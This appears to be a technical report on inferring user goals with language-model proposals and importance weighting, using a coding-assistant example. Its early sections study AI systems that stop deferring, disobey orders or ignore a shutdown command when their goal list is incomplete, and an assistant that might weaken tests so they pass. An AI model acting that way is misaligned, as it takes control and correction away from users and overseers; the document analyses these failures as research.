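Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess (C is not the goal from the coding example). Greater uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, and a less reliable human weakens it. Deferring is not always desirable. For example, a car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an incomplete list of candidate goals can make a robot act with the same confidence without good reason.

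Neth shows how little error it takes for an assistant to stop consulting its user. An assistant is considering whether to book a hotel whose value to its user could be anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth .9 × 45, or 40.5, if the user's answer always reflects the user's real preference. If more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking. If the proposer had left out every goal that would make the hotel unwelcome, the omitted goals would have a total probability of only .1, but booking would appear to be worth 45 and asking could never be worth more. Any chance of a misleading answer would then make the assistant book at once.

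Neth points out that Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to hear the user's answer, but not to obey it. In the original hotel example, the assistant books whatever the user says if 2 per cent of answers are misleading.

These results assume an agent that maximises expected value, and Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to this rule. The assumption fits better where a program uses the posterior to choose between acting and asking. A coding assistant that failed to defer would usually go ahead without asking, since the user can normally still stop the program.

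#### When the argument fails

Leaving the real goal off the list removes the reason to defer only if the remaining goals agree about the action. Suppose the assistant is considering skipping the failing tests, which is worth 1 under B and −1 under A. With only A and B on the list, deferring is worth .545 and acting is worth .091, so the assistant defers. A user who wants D can then stop it, even though D is not on the list.

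But the assistant will misread the refusal. If it assumes that users answer correctly, it concludes that the user wants A, gives that goal a probability of 1, and has no reason to ask before it starts rewriting the code. An agent with an incomplete list of goals can thus become certain of a wrong one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* notes that uncertainty about what people want makes a difference only while there is information left to gain.

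Uncertainty does not help if it concerns only details. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI can still learn which colour people prefer, but every hypothesis it holds favours making paperclips.

#### Orders that no listed goal supports

Milli and colleagues study a robot that treats a human's orders as evidence about the human's preferences, then does whatever its estimate of those preferences favours. They prove that the robot carries out an order only if some estimate available to it makes that order the best action. In the coding example, a user might say "change nothing, and show me when the tests began to fail." If A and B are the only candidate goals, changing something always appears better than changing nothing.

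Milli and colleagues simulated this with tasks that had ten possible actions, where the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct model, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A missing feature is a more severe fault than one missing goal, because it excludes a whole family of preferences. But leaving out a goal is probably still worse than including an extra one, since evidence can rule out the extra goal but can't add the missing one.

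They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the same action. With the right features, the actions should nearly always match, so frequent mismatches are a reason to stay obedient. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing, and when none were missing the robot eventually did as well as it did without the test.

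*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case that would pass the test. A robot records two different actions as the same one and always performs the worse of the two. Whenever the human chooses the better action, the robot records a correct prediction, so it passes the test and goes on performing the worse action indefinitely. A coding assistant could fail in this way if it did not distinguish repairing code so that its tests pass from weakening the tests.

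Carey's main example shows how much harm the error can do. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, depending on the human's preferences, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the robot takes the action whatever the human orders. The loss of 50 occurs 5 per cent of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the best case. Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it.

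#### Replies to the argument

The fault lies in the prior, and in principle a prior covering every possible goal would remove it. Even a very small probability on the right goal can be enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place and two remain. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves first.

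Someone who wants the first shape must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the second could start with either block and so would place it at the side half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If that shape's prior probability is b, its posterior cannot exceed 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, this bound is below one half, and the robot completes the second shape whatever the person does.

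Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses each move with the robot's reaction in mind. A person who wanted the second shape would then start with the block on top, so a block at the side clearly signals the first shape. If the robot assumes a perfectly rational person, this works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, but it can't work when the prior is 0.

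That limit matters for systems that draw hypotheses from a language model. The model may give nearly every goal some chance of being suggested, but after a finite number of draws, most goals are never drawn and so have a probability of exactly zero. Neth adds that specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences themselves, the task that uncertainty was meant to avoid.

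Another reply is that imperfect deference may be safe enough. The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines an off-switch game with many rounds, in which a robot told to switch off may stay on to find out whether the human would welcome some other action. However, such robots typically wait or ask again, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human just rejected. The post suggests that this behaviour may prevent the worst outcomes, and that a robot which asked before every small action would be useless anyway.

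This reassurance depends on the robot treating a rejection as evidence that the plan is bad. If every listed goal favours the plan, the robot can only interpret a rejection as a human mistake. A comment on the post makes the same exception for an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream and will not change its mind when that person asks for chocolate. The comment defends the policy of asking only when in doubt, provided the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated. An assistant that gives B .545 when the correct figure is .273 is not well calibrated.

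If uncertainty can't guarantee deference, designers can build deference in separately. Carey shows that a robot with a hard-coded response to the shutdown command is safer in the example with the reversed sign. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, and this strategy is worth .9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty version will avoid them. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove or evade it.

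*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds explicit rewards and penalties to a one-round off-switch game, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes later options. This penalty doesn't depend on which goals the proposer has suggested, so it would count against permanently deleting test files even if every goal on the list favoured deletion.

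## When does importance weighting correct the bias?

Importance weighting stops a goal from gaining probability just because the proposer suggests it often. It works when the proposer has a reasonable chance of suggesting each plausible goal and the system draws enough suggestions to reflect those chances.

### The weight and its average

The importance weight divides a goal's score by the probability that the proposer suggests it:

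w(g) = P(g) L(e|g) / Q(g|e)

When a system adds up the weights of its draws, each goal's share is proportional to Q(g|e) × w(g). With this weight, Q cancels and leaves P(g) L(e|g), as Bayes' rule requires. The average weight over many draws is also informative:

Σ Q(g|e) × P(g) L(e|g) / Q(g|e) = Σ P(g) L(e|g) = P(e)

This is the probability of the evidence, the total that Bayes' rule divides by. The table applies the weights to 100 typical draws from the coding assistant's proposer.

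| Goal | Prior × likelihood | Q | Weight | Draws | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the code | .050 | .70 | .071 | 70 | 5.0 | .227 |
| B: passing build today | .060 | .20 | .30 | 20 | 6.0 | .273 |
| C: delete tests of retired features | .090 | .09 | 1.0 | 9 | 9.0 | .409 |
| D: find out why tests fail | .020 | .01 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | .091 |
| Total | .220 | 1.00 | | 100 | 22.0 | 1.000 |

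The shares match the correct posterior, and the average weight is .22. One draw of D counts as much as 28 draws of A, which makes up for how rarely the proposer suggests D.

The same formula works for any text a language model writes. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) uses it to produce sentences with a given grammatical structure. The prior is the language model's probability for the sentence, and the likelihood is the probability that the sentence has that structure.

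Q cancels only where it is greater than zero. If the proposer could never suggest C or D, the sum would cover only A and B, and the average weight would settle at .110 instead of .220. The method therefore requires Q to be positive for every goal whose posterior is positive, which is called the support condition. When a proposer breaks this condition, the omitted goal gets what Xefteri and colleagues call a "false zero", which more draws cannot remove. Language models usually give almost any sentence some tiny probability, but common settings that discard unlikely words, or that always choose the most likely one, set many of these probabilities to exactly zero.

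### Rescaling the weights

Because P(e) is unknown in advance, a system divides each goal's total weight by the total for all the draws, a method called self-normalised importance sampling. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of P(e), meaning that it is correct on average over many runs, for any number of draws. But the resulting shares are biased when draws are few, because the same random draws affect both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

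Importance weighting moves the average answer from Q towards the posterior as the number of draws grows. The bias is largest with a single draw, because whichever goal is drawn gets a probability of one. The average over many runs is then Q itself, with .70 for A and .09 for C. With two draws, C's average rises to .154. With 20 draws, C's average is .373 and A's is .263, against correct values of .409 and .227.

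Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a general limit on this bias. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the bias is at most 4ρ/N, where N is the number of draws and ρ measures the mismatch between posterior and proposer:

ρ = Σ P(g|e)² / Q(g|e)

The mean squared error has the same limit. In the example ρ is 3.13, so the limit is about 12.5/N. At 20 draws that comes to .63, which is too large to be useful, but the formula shows that the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of draws. Random error shrinks only with the square root of that number and is usually the larger problem. With 20 draws, C's share typically misses the correct value by about .2.

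### Goals that do not turn up

A goal with positive probability under Q will eventually be drawn, but a system makes only a limited number of draws, and weighting cannot add a goal that is missing from them. The table shows three possible runs of 20 draws each.

| Draws | A | B | C | D | Missing posterior mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A, 4 B | .488 | .512 | 0 | 0 | .500 |
| 14 A, 4 B, 2 C | .238 | .286 | .476 | 0 | .091 |
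| 13 A, 4 B, 2 C, 1 D | .152 | .196 | .326 | .326 | 0 |
| Correct posterior | .227 | .273 | .409 | .091 | |

D is absent from 82 per cent of such runs, and in those it receives no probability. When it does appear, a single draw makes it look as probable as C. D's share averages .068 over many runs, which is fairly close to .091, but hardly any single run gives a share near .091. A nearly correct average is therefore of little use to an assistant that answers each request from one run.

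Capping the weights makes these jumps smaller. One established rule, which Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, limits each weight to the average weight multiplied by the square root of the number of draws. In the run that found D, the cap is 1.37, and D's share falls from .326 to .249. The rule adds some bias towards goals that the proposer suggests often, because it lowers the weights of goals that the proposer rarely suggests. Capping doesn't help a run in which D is missing.

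### How many draws a poor match costs

The effective sample size estimates how many draws from the correct posterior would be as informative as the weighted draws:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The sums run over the draws. ESS equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the others. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that ESS is approximately N/ρ. For the example's proposer, this is 32 per cent of the number of draws, so 20 draws give an ESS of about 6.

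The quantity ρ − 1, here 2.13, is the chi-squared divergence from the proposer to the posterior. It is also the variance of the weights when they are scaled to average one. Suggesting a goal too rarely raises ρ more than suggesting it too often. Goal A contributes only .07 to ρ, although the proposer suggests it three times as often as it should, while C and D, which it suggests too rarely, contribute 1.86 and .83. Domke concludes that the language model's distribution should be broad, so that it does not give a vanishingly small chance to a candidate that explains the data well. Moving .11 of the proposal probability from A to C, which lowers A from .70 to .59, would raise the effective sample size from 32 to 47 per cent. A designer might achieve something similar by mixing in suggestions from a second proposer.

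The 32 per cent figure hides large differences between goals. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that the usual formula does not account for what the system is estimating. By the standard large-sample approximation, the example's 20 weighted draws are equivalent to about 17 draws from the posterior for estimating the probability of A, but to little more than 2 for estimating the probability of D. The usual formula also leaves out the bias from rescaling, so it can overstate the effective sample size when there are few draws.

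#### A result for larger problems

Four goals make an easy case. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show how the cost grows in harder ones, using a different measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(g|e) ln( P(g|e) / Q(g|e) )

They prove that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) draws are both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates. In the example, KL is .65 and exp(KL) is 1.9, but two draws are plainly not enough. The theorem is informative only when the logarithm of the weight varies little compared with KL, and here it varies too much. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) makes the related point that the exact bounds are more informative than the simple threshold because they include this variation.

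The result becomes useful when a goal has many parts. Suppose a user asks the assistant to prepare a software release and leaves ten choices open, each with four options, and the proposer is as badly matched on each choice as it is in the example. There are more than a million possible goals. KL divergence adds up over independent choices, so here it is 6.5, and the threshold is about 660 draws. That threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the logarithm of the weight typically varies by 3.6, so the weight itself varies by a factor of about 35 in either direction.

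With far fewer draws, importance weighting usually fails by missing posterior mass. The theorem implies that if the system makes 25 draws, then in at least four runs out of five it gives all the probability to a group of goals whose true total is only about one third. The other two thirds belongs to goals that the proposer suggests too rarely to appear.

Using ρ in place of exp(KL) raises the requirement for the same problem to about 91,000 draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) helps explain the gap, since mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error remains moderate, because squaring gives great importance to rare runs with enormous weights. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that the number of draws must grow as fast as ρ when the weight stays close to its typical value under the posterior, in which case ρ and exp(KL) nearly agree. They acknowledge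 that this condition may fail in problems with many dimensions. For an assistant that needs a reasonable answer in most runs, the smaller figure of 660 is probably the better guide, but even that many suggestions per request would be slow and expensive.

### Why the usual checks can miss an absent goal

Effective sample size is a popular check because a system can calculate it from the weights alone, but goals that have not been sampled contribute no weights. In the run of 16 A and 4 B, the effective sample size is 12.4 out of 20, although half the posterior is missing. It falls as the list of goals becomes more complete, to 7.3 when two draws of C appear and to 5.8 when D appears as well.

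If all five draws produce A, which happens in about one run in six, the score is a perfect 5 out of 5. Resampling can also produce a perfect score. It copies goals with large weights, drops those with small weights, and then makes all the weights equal. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula then returns the full number of draws even if all the resampled goals are identical.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a related check, which estimates the variance of the result from the sample itself, can pass too early. For any proposer and target, the check is very likely to pass within a number of draws that depends only on the chosen tolerance, but the number of draws actually needed has no upper limit. They suspect self-normalised versions have the same problem, but do not prove it.

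They suggest instead measuring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. If this share is below a threshold such as .01, the sample is probably large enough. They also give an example in which this check fails. Suppose a proposer chooses evenly among 100,000 goals, one of which has just over half the posterior, while the others share the rest equally. A run of 200 draws misses the important goal 99.8 per cent of the time. In those runs all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 200. The largest weight's share, averaged over all runs, is only .007, which is below the threshold.

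#### The Pareto diagnostic

Vehtari and colleagues look at the shape of the largest weights instead of their variance. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves that describes how quickly extreme values become rarer, to the largest weights, using up to a fifth of the draws. If the shape parameter, k, is high, the goals not yet drawn probably include some with much larger weights. The method also replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve, which makes the estimates steadier.

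A reliable estimate needs roughly 10^(1/(1 − k)) draws, or 100 when k is .5 and about 2,150 when k is .7. The method gives a warning if the estimated k exceeds 1 − 1/log₁₀(N) or .7, whichever is smaller. In one test, researchers took 10,000 draws from a proposer that resembled the target but had slightly heavier tails. As they raised the number of dimensions to 1,024, the estimates became useless even though the weights had a finite variance. The estimated k was high enough to trigger the warning.

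The test concerned smooth, continuous quantities and thousands of draws. In goal inference, the weights come from separate goals, often with very few draws. With 20 draws, the method fits its curve to only four weights, then pulls the estimate of k towards a default of .5, which counts as much as ten more weights. Even a well-behaved set of weights with an initial estimate of 0 ends up at .36, above the limit of .23 for 20 draws. We can therefore learn little about the proposer from a warning with so few draws.

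The diagnostic can also give false reassurance with more draws, because it extrapolates only from the weights in the sample. In the case with 100,000 goals, the sampled weights are equal, so they show no sign of a heavy tail. Vehtari and colleagues accept that such discrete examples exist, but report seeing this behaviour in their simulations and applications only with very small samples. That is weak reassurance for goal inference, because language-model proposals are discrete and often few. A bad result from any of these checks is a reason to draw more suggestions, but the list may be incomplete even when the results are good.

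### Scoring each distinct goal once

The alternative is to merge repeated suggestions and score each distinct goal once by prior times likelihood, which does not need Q. As in the original example, this gives the exact posterior if the run has found all four goals.

This method also works when the suggestions are not random draws. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, wanted completions that suited both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They used a search procedure to collect 200 completions from GPT-2, multiplied each one's probabilities under the two prompts, and normalised over the 200. The results had a correlation of .958 with the probabilities from a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. The search did not choose completions at random, so an importance weight would have had no obvious Q to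 divide by. In practice, there is also no obvious Q when a single prompt asks a language model for ten different goals.

For a short list of goals, scoring each goal once is never worse than importance weighting on the same draws, provided that the merging and the scores are correct. Scoring each goal once leaves a total error of m, the missing posterior mass, which is the smallest error possible for any method that gives probability only to the goals it has found. Importance weighting misses the same goals and adds random error among those it has found. In the run that found D once, importance weighting gives D a probability of .326, while scoring each goal once gives the correct .091.

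#### When goals are too numerous to repeat

The comparison changes when the goals are so specific that few suggestions repeat. Suppose each of the four goals comes in 1,000 equally likely versions, which differ in the files to change or the tests to delete. Each version has a thousandth of the original goal's prior and proposal probability, but the same likelihood. A run of 100 draws now produces almost 100 different goals, about 70 of them versions of A.

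Scoring each distinct goal once would then give the versions of A a combined probability of about .63. This is the same error as weighting every draw by prior times likelihood, because almost none of the draws are duplicates that could be merged. The importance weights are unchanged, since the factor of 1,000 cancels, and they still give A's versions about .227. Both methods miss nearly all the individual versions, but importance weighting can still estimate whether the user wants a repair or a deletion, because the weighted draws represent the missing versions. Scoring each distinct goal once would become accurate only after the system had found most of the versions, which would take many draws because each version of D has a proposal probability of 1 in 100,000.

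Importance weighting is therefore better when the possible goals far outnumber the draws and the decision depends on broad groups of goals. It needs the proposal probability Q for each draw, or at least an unbiased estimate of the weight, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) shows. Scoring each distinct goal once is better when the list is short and the system can recognise repeats, as is often the case when an assistant chooses among a few courses of action.

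Different wordings of one goal can cause errors in importance weighting, as they can when the system scores each goal once. If the system divides a goal's full prior by the probability of just one wording, a goal with seven possible wordings receives seven times its proper weight on average. To avoid this, the system must either use the total probability of all seven wordings as Q or split the prior among them.

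## What if the chance of proposing a goal cannot be computed?

Importance weighting divides each goal's score by Q(g|e), the probability that the proposer suggests that goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could calculate Q in their word-guessing experiment because their proposer was a simple statistical model of letter sequences and each goal was an English word with one spelling. Their program divided each proposed word's score by Q, then added up the weights of identical words.

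Q is harder to compute when the proposer is a language model. The model assigns probabilities to sentences, and many sentences can express the same goal. It may also reason in writing before it proposes a goal, and its provider may not disclose any probabilities.

### One goal in many wordings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of one exact sentence. Suppose the coding assistant's proposer can express A (repair the code) in any of four sentences, with probabilities .40, .15, .10 and .05. Q for A is their sum, .70.

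A system that treats the four sentences as four goals overcounts A even if it never uses Q. Each sentence gets A's full score of .050, so A's total is .200, while the other three goals still total .170. A's posterior rises from .227 to .54, and C's (delete the tests of retired features) falls from .409 to .243.

The remedy is to group sentences that mean the same thing and treat each group as one goal. A system that scores each distinct goal once then gives each group a single score, and a system that uses importance weights adds up the probabilities of the sentences in each group to find Q. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds up probabilities this way to measure how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer.

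That method counts only the wordings in its sample, so its sum can be lower than the true total. A system that used such sums as Q would give too much weight to goals with many rare wordings. Suppose C has nine wordings, each with probability .01, and a run of 20 draws contains 14 of A, 4 of B and 2 of C in different wordings. The sum for C is .02 instead of .09, so each draw of C gets 4.5 times its proper weight. Even if the sums for A and B are complete, C's share rises from .476 to .80.

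Chan and Cotterell avoid this problem because their prior and their proposal distribution both give a separate probability to each piece of code, even when several pieces do the same thing. Their system weights each piece separately, then adds up the weights of pieces that behave alike. It doesn't need to find every version, because the prior is already divided among them. A prior taken from records of what users wanted isn't divided this way, so the designer would have to divide it.

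#### Merging goals that differ

The system can also group goals too broadly. Suppose it merges A with B (get a passing build today by any quick change) because both end with passing tests. The group's posterior is .50, higher than C's. If the assistant acts on the sentence "repair the code", it is right only 23 per cent of the time. If the system instead scores only that sentence and discards the other, B's share is lost and C rises to .563.

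A common test for whether two sentences mean the same thing uses a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* merges two answers only if each implies the other. "Repair the code so that the tests pass" implies "get the tests to pass", but not the other way round, so this test should not merge A and B.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead groups answers to a question by asking a language model whether two answers are the same. To save time, it compares each new answer only with the most probable member of each group. This assumes that two answers which match a third also match each other, which can be false for vague goals. For example, "remove the failing tests" could match both "delete the tests of retired features" and "skip whatever fails today",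 but those two call for different actions.

Programs allow a stricter test, because a system can run them. Chan and Cotterell group programs that return the same outputs on a sample of inputs. If the sample is small, programs that differ on other inputs share a group, and the returned program is often wrong even though it passed every comparison. They prove a limit on this error. If a program has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and matches the right program on 64 random inputs, then, with 95 per cent confidence, the two disagree on at most 15 per cent of all inputs. With 256 inputs, the limit is 4 per cent.

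Comparing statistical models by the data they generate is less reliable. Xu tried a standard test on two models that differed only in whether measurement errors followed a normal curve or one with slightly heavier tails. The test told them apart at most 10 per cent of the time, whatever the sample size. Xu considers wrongly merging two different models worse than failing to match two equivalent ones. Missed matches do no harm in Large Language Bayes, because repeated programs there reflect the prior, but they matter when a system scores each distinct goal once, as the rise of A to .54 shows.

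Merging two goals is harmless when they call for the same action at the same risk. For example, a coding assistant can merge "delete the old tests to save time" with "delete the old tests to tidy the project", but it needs to keep "delete the old tests" separate from "skip the old tests", even though the wording is similar.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a language model reasons first, the same goal can follow many different reasoning texts. Writing r for a reasoning text, the probability of proposing a goal is

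Q(g|e) = Σ q(r|e) q(g|e, r)

Here q(r|e) is the probability that the model writes text r, q(g|e, r) is the probability that it then names goal g, and the sum runs over every text it could write, which is far too many to list. A system also can't use the probability that the model names the goal without reasoning first, because that is a different quantity, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out.

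Importance weighting doesn't strictly need Q, however. It needs 1/Q, and an estimate that is correct on average will do. Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2022), in *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables*, show how to obtain one from the single reasoning text that the model happened to write. The method uses a second distribution, v(r|g), which guesses how probable each text is, given that the model ended up naming g. The estimate is

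v(r|g) / [q(r|e) q(g|e, r)]

Among the draws that produce g, text r occurs with probability q(r|e) q(g|e, r) / Q(g|e). Multiplying the estimate by this probability gives v(r|g) / Q(g|e). Summing over all texts gives an average of 1/Q(g|e), because the values of v(r|g) sum to 1.

The simplest choice for v is q(r|e). The estimate then becomes 1/q(g|e, r), one divided by the probability of the goal given the text before it. Suppose the coding assistant's proposer can write only two reasoning texts, one about the failing tests and one about the retired features. The table shows the result for C, whose prior times likelihood is .090.

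| Reasoning text | Probability of text | Chance of C after it | Share of C's draws | Estimate of 1/Q | Weight of a draw of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | .8 | .05 | .444 | 20 | 1.80 |
| Retired features | .2 | .25 | .556 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Overall | 1.0 | .09 | 1.000 | 11.1 | 1.00 |

Q is .8 × .05 + .2 × .25, or .09, so the correct weight is 1/.09, or about 11.1. The individual weights of 20 and 4 are both wrong, but their average is .444 × 20 + .556 × 4, which equals the correct weight.

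Lew and colleagues prove that random errors in estimating 1/Q add a term to the usual variance of the weights. If we count only the errors for C, the effective sample size in the example falls from 32 to about 25 per cent of the draws. The extra term disappears if v matches the true probabilities of the texts given the goal.

The same identity applies when a goal can be worded in several ways, with the exact sentence replacing the reasoning text. Dividing the goal's prior among its possible wordings is the same as choosing v.

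#### Texts that can never lead to the goal

The method fails if v gives probability to a text that can never produce the goal. Suppose the chance of C is 0 after the text about failing tests and .45 after the text about retired features. Q is still .09, so the estimate should average 1/.09, or 11.1. But every draw of C now follows the second text, so the estimate is always 1/.45, or 2.2. C gets a fifth of its proper weight because v gave .8 of its probability to a text that never comes before C. If the other weights are right, C's posterior falls from .409 to .122, and more draws do not correct the error.

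Replacing the zero chance with a tiny one restores the correct average but hardly helps in practice. If C follows the first text with probability .0001, and the overall Q is unchanged, about one draw in 12,500 produces C after that text and has a weight of 900. Nearly all runs include no such draw and still underweight C about fivefold. Lew and colleagues warn that estimates of this type are notorious for potentially infinite variance when v is the distribution of texts before the answer is known.

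Written reasoning is likely to cause this problem, because it usually determines the answer before the model states it. After a text that ends "so the user wants a repair", the probability of naming A is close to 1. If every text points to one goal this clearly, the estimate of 1/Q is about 1 for every draw, whichever goal it names. The weights then reduce to prior times likelihood, and A gets .633, as it would without any correction.

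A better v takes the goal into account. One option would be to tell a language model which goal the reasoning reached and ask how probable the text is given that goal. In the example with 0 and .45, such a v would give all its probability to the second text, and the estimate would be 1/(.2 × .45), which is exactly right. If v gave half its probability to texts that cannot lead to C, C would get half its proper weight.

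Length is also a problem, because errors in v multiply from one token to the next. Lew and colleagues saw a similar effect with proposals generated through a chain of random numerical steps. A simple method of guessing the steps in reverse lost accuracy after 15 to 25 steps, but following up to 50 possible histories at once and dropping the improbable ones removed the decline. Reasoning texts often run to thousands of tokens, so good estimates would probably take a lot of compute.

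The approach can work well when the hidden steps have a clear structure. Lew and colleagues used it to correct typing errors in 1,000 entries from Medicare hospital records. Their proposer put each entry in its own group, then merged groups at random, favouring mergers that explained the data. Many sequences of mergers lead to the same final grouping, so they could not calculate Q directly. Using estimated reciprocals, the program identified every typing error, whereas an earlier system had reached 90 per cent accuracy. On a simple artificial dataset, the method did no better than a standard one.

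*Probabilistic Programming with Stochastic Probabilities* (Lew, Ghavamizadeh and colleagues, 2023) automates the construction of such estimates for programs that make random choices. In six test problems, the added noise mostly did not affect how the results converged. Programmers write these random choices explicitly, whereas a language model's reasoning is free text.

#### Averaging over fresh reasoning

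A more direct method is to generate several new reasoning texts, find the probability of the goal after each one, and average the results to estimate Q. This estimate is unbiased, but its reciprocal is a biased estimate of 1/Q. With one new text in the original example, the reciprocal is 20 with probability .8 and 4 with probability .2, so it averages 16.8 instead of the correct 11.1. C therefore gets about 50 per cent too much weight. With 20 new texts the excess is only 4 per cent, and the same texts can be reused for every goal.

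*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also combines several reasoning texts, but does so to find an answer that many of them support. This suits a mathematics problem with one right answer. For goal proposals, it would strengthen the bias, because the goal with the widest support is the one with the highest Q.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Both methods need the language model's token probabilities, which a commercial interface may not provide. Ellis had this problem with GPT-4 and settled for removing repeated suggestions and scoring each remaining one by its prior times its likelihood.

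Recognising repeats is difficult here too. Ellis's better prior scores each sentence by features of its content, so two sentences with similar meanings should get similar scores. A concept that appears in four wordings may therefore count about four times. Ellis tuned the prior to match human judgments, which may correct some of this overcounting.

A system could instead estimate Q by counting how often each goal comes up. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a measure of uncertainty that uses the frequency of each group of answers in place of its probability, which cannot be computed. But estimating Q from the same run that proposed the goals gives the same result as scoring each goal once. If a goal appears n times in N draws, each draw gets the weight P(g) L(e|g) × N/n, so the n draws together get N × P(g) L(e|g), which does not depend on n.

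Counting goals in a separate run avoids the cancellation but is unreliable for rare goals. If the assistant makes 100 extra draws to estimate Q, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is D (find out why the tests began to fail). The system would then have to divide by zero whenever D appeared in the main run.

Another option is to use an open model's probabilities, but this corrects for the open model's proposal bias rather than the closed model's. Suppose the open model would suggest A, B, C and D with probabilities .40, .30, .20 and .10. Dividing the closed model's draws by these probabilities gives A a share of .51, far above the correct .227.

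It is safer to let the open model make the proposals as well. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a program that directs a much smaller open model, Llama-3.2-1B, and reads its token probabilities. When the program restricts which words the small model may use, or gives it a more specific prompt than the one that defines the prior, importance weights can correct for the difference. This arrangement did better than GPT-4o alone on sentences and puzzles with tight constraints. In goal inference, however, a small model may miss goals that a larger one would find.

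A designer can also avoid computing Q, the chance of proposing a goal, by keeping some evidence out of the prompt, as Large Language Bayes does. This works if the model proposes each goal as often as real users have it.

#### Temperature

An interface that does report probabilities may report the wrong ones. Most language models have a temperature setting, T, which controls how random their choices are. The setting raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and lower settings favour the most probable tokens.

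Suppose each goal is a single token and T is .5, which squares the probabilities and renormalizes them. A's chance rises from .70 to .91, and C's falls from .09 to .015. If the interface still reports the probabilities at T = 1, dividing by them leaves one factor of Q uncorrected, and A's posterior comes to .633, the same as weighting by prior times likelihood gives at T = 1.

For longer sentences, the rescaling happens at every token. Correcting for it requires the probability of every token the model could have chosen at each step. Sampling at T = 1 avoids the problem, but the proposals may be worse. Chan and Cotterell found that written reasoning and a tuned temperature improved their programs, so they used both but ignored them when calculating the weights. In their tests, this approximation did about as well as exact weights.

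#### Asking for a list

Many systems prompt the model for several different goals at once. Each goal then depends on the earlier ones, so Q no longer gives the chance that a goal appears. For example, the model might choose the first of two goals according to Q, and the second according to Q with the first goal removed.

| Goal | Q | Chance of appearing in a list of two |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair the code | .70 | .951 |
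| B: passing build today | .20 | .688 |
| C: delete tests of retired features | .09 | .323 |
| D: find out why tests fail | .01 | .037 |

A appears at only 1.4 times the rate given by Q, because it can't appear twice, while C appears at 3.6 times its rate. Dividing by Q therefore gives C too much weight and A too little. Over many lists, C's share of the total weight would be .48 and A's .10. The correct divisor is the chance of appearing anywhere in the list, but a real model may not choose its second item by this simple rule, so the system would have to estimate that chance from many lists.

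It is usually better to treat the list as a set of candidates and score each one once. Lists then have an advantage over independent draws, since two draws would include C only 17 per cent of the time. But once a model has listed its distinct goals, it may fill the remaining places with rewordings, so the system still has to merge them.

### When the wording changes the score

The numerator of the importance weight can also depend on wording. In Large Language Bayes, each program's weight is its marginal likelihood, which Domke cannot calculate exactly for most programs. The system instead fits a bell-shaped distribution to the unknowns and uses it to calculate a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The bound is closer to the true value when the distribution fits better.

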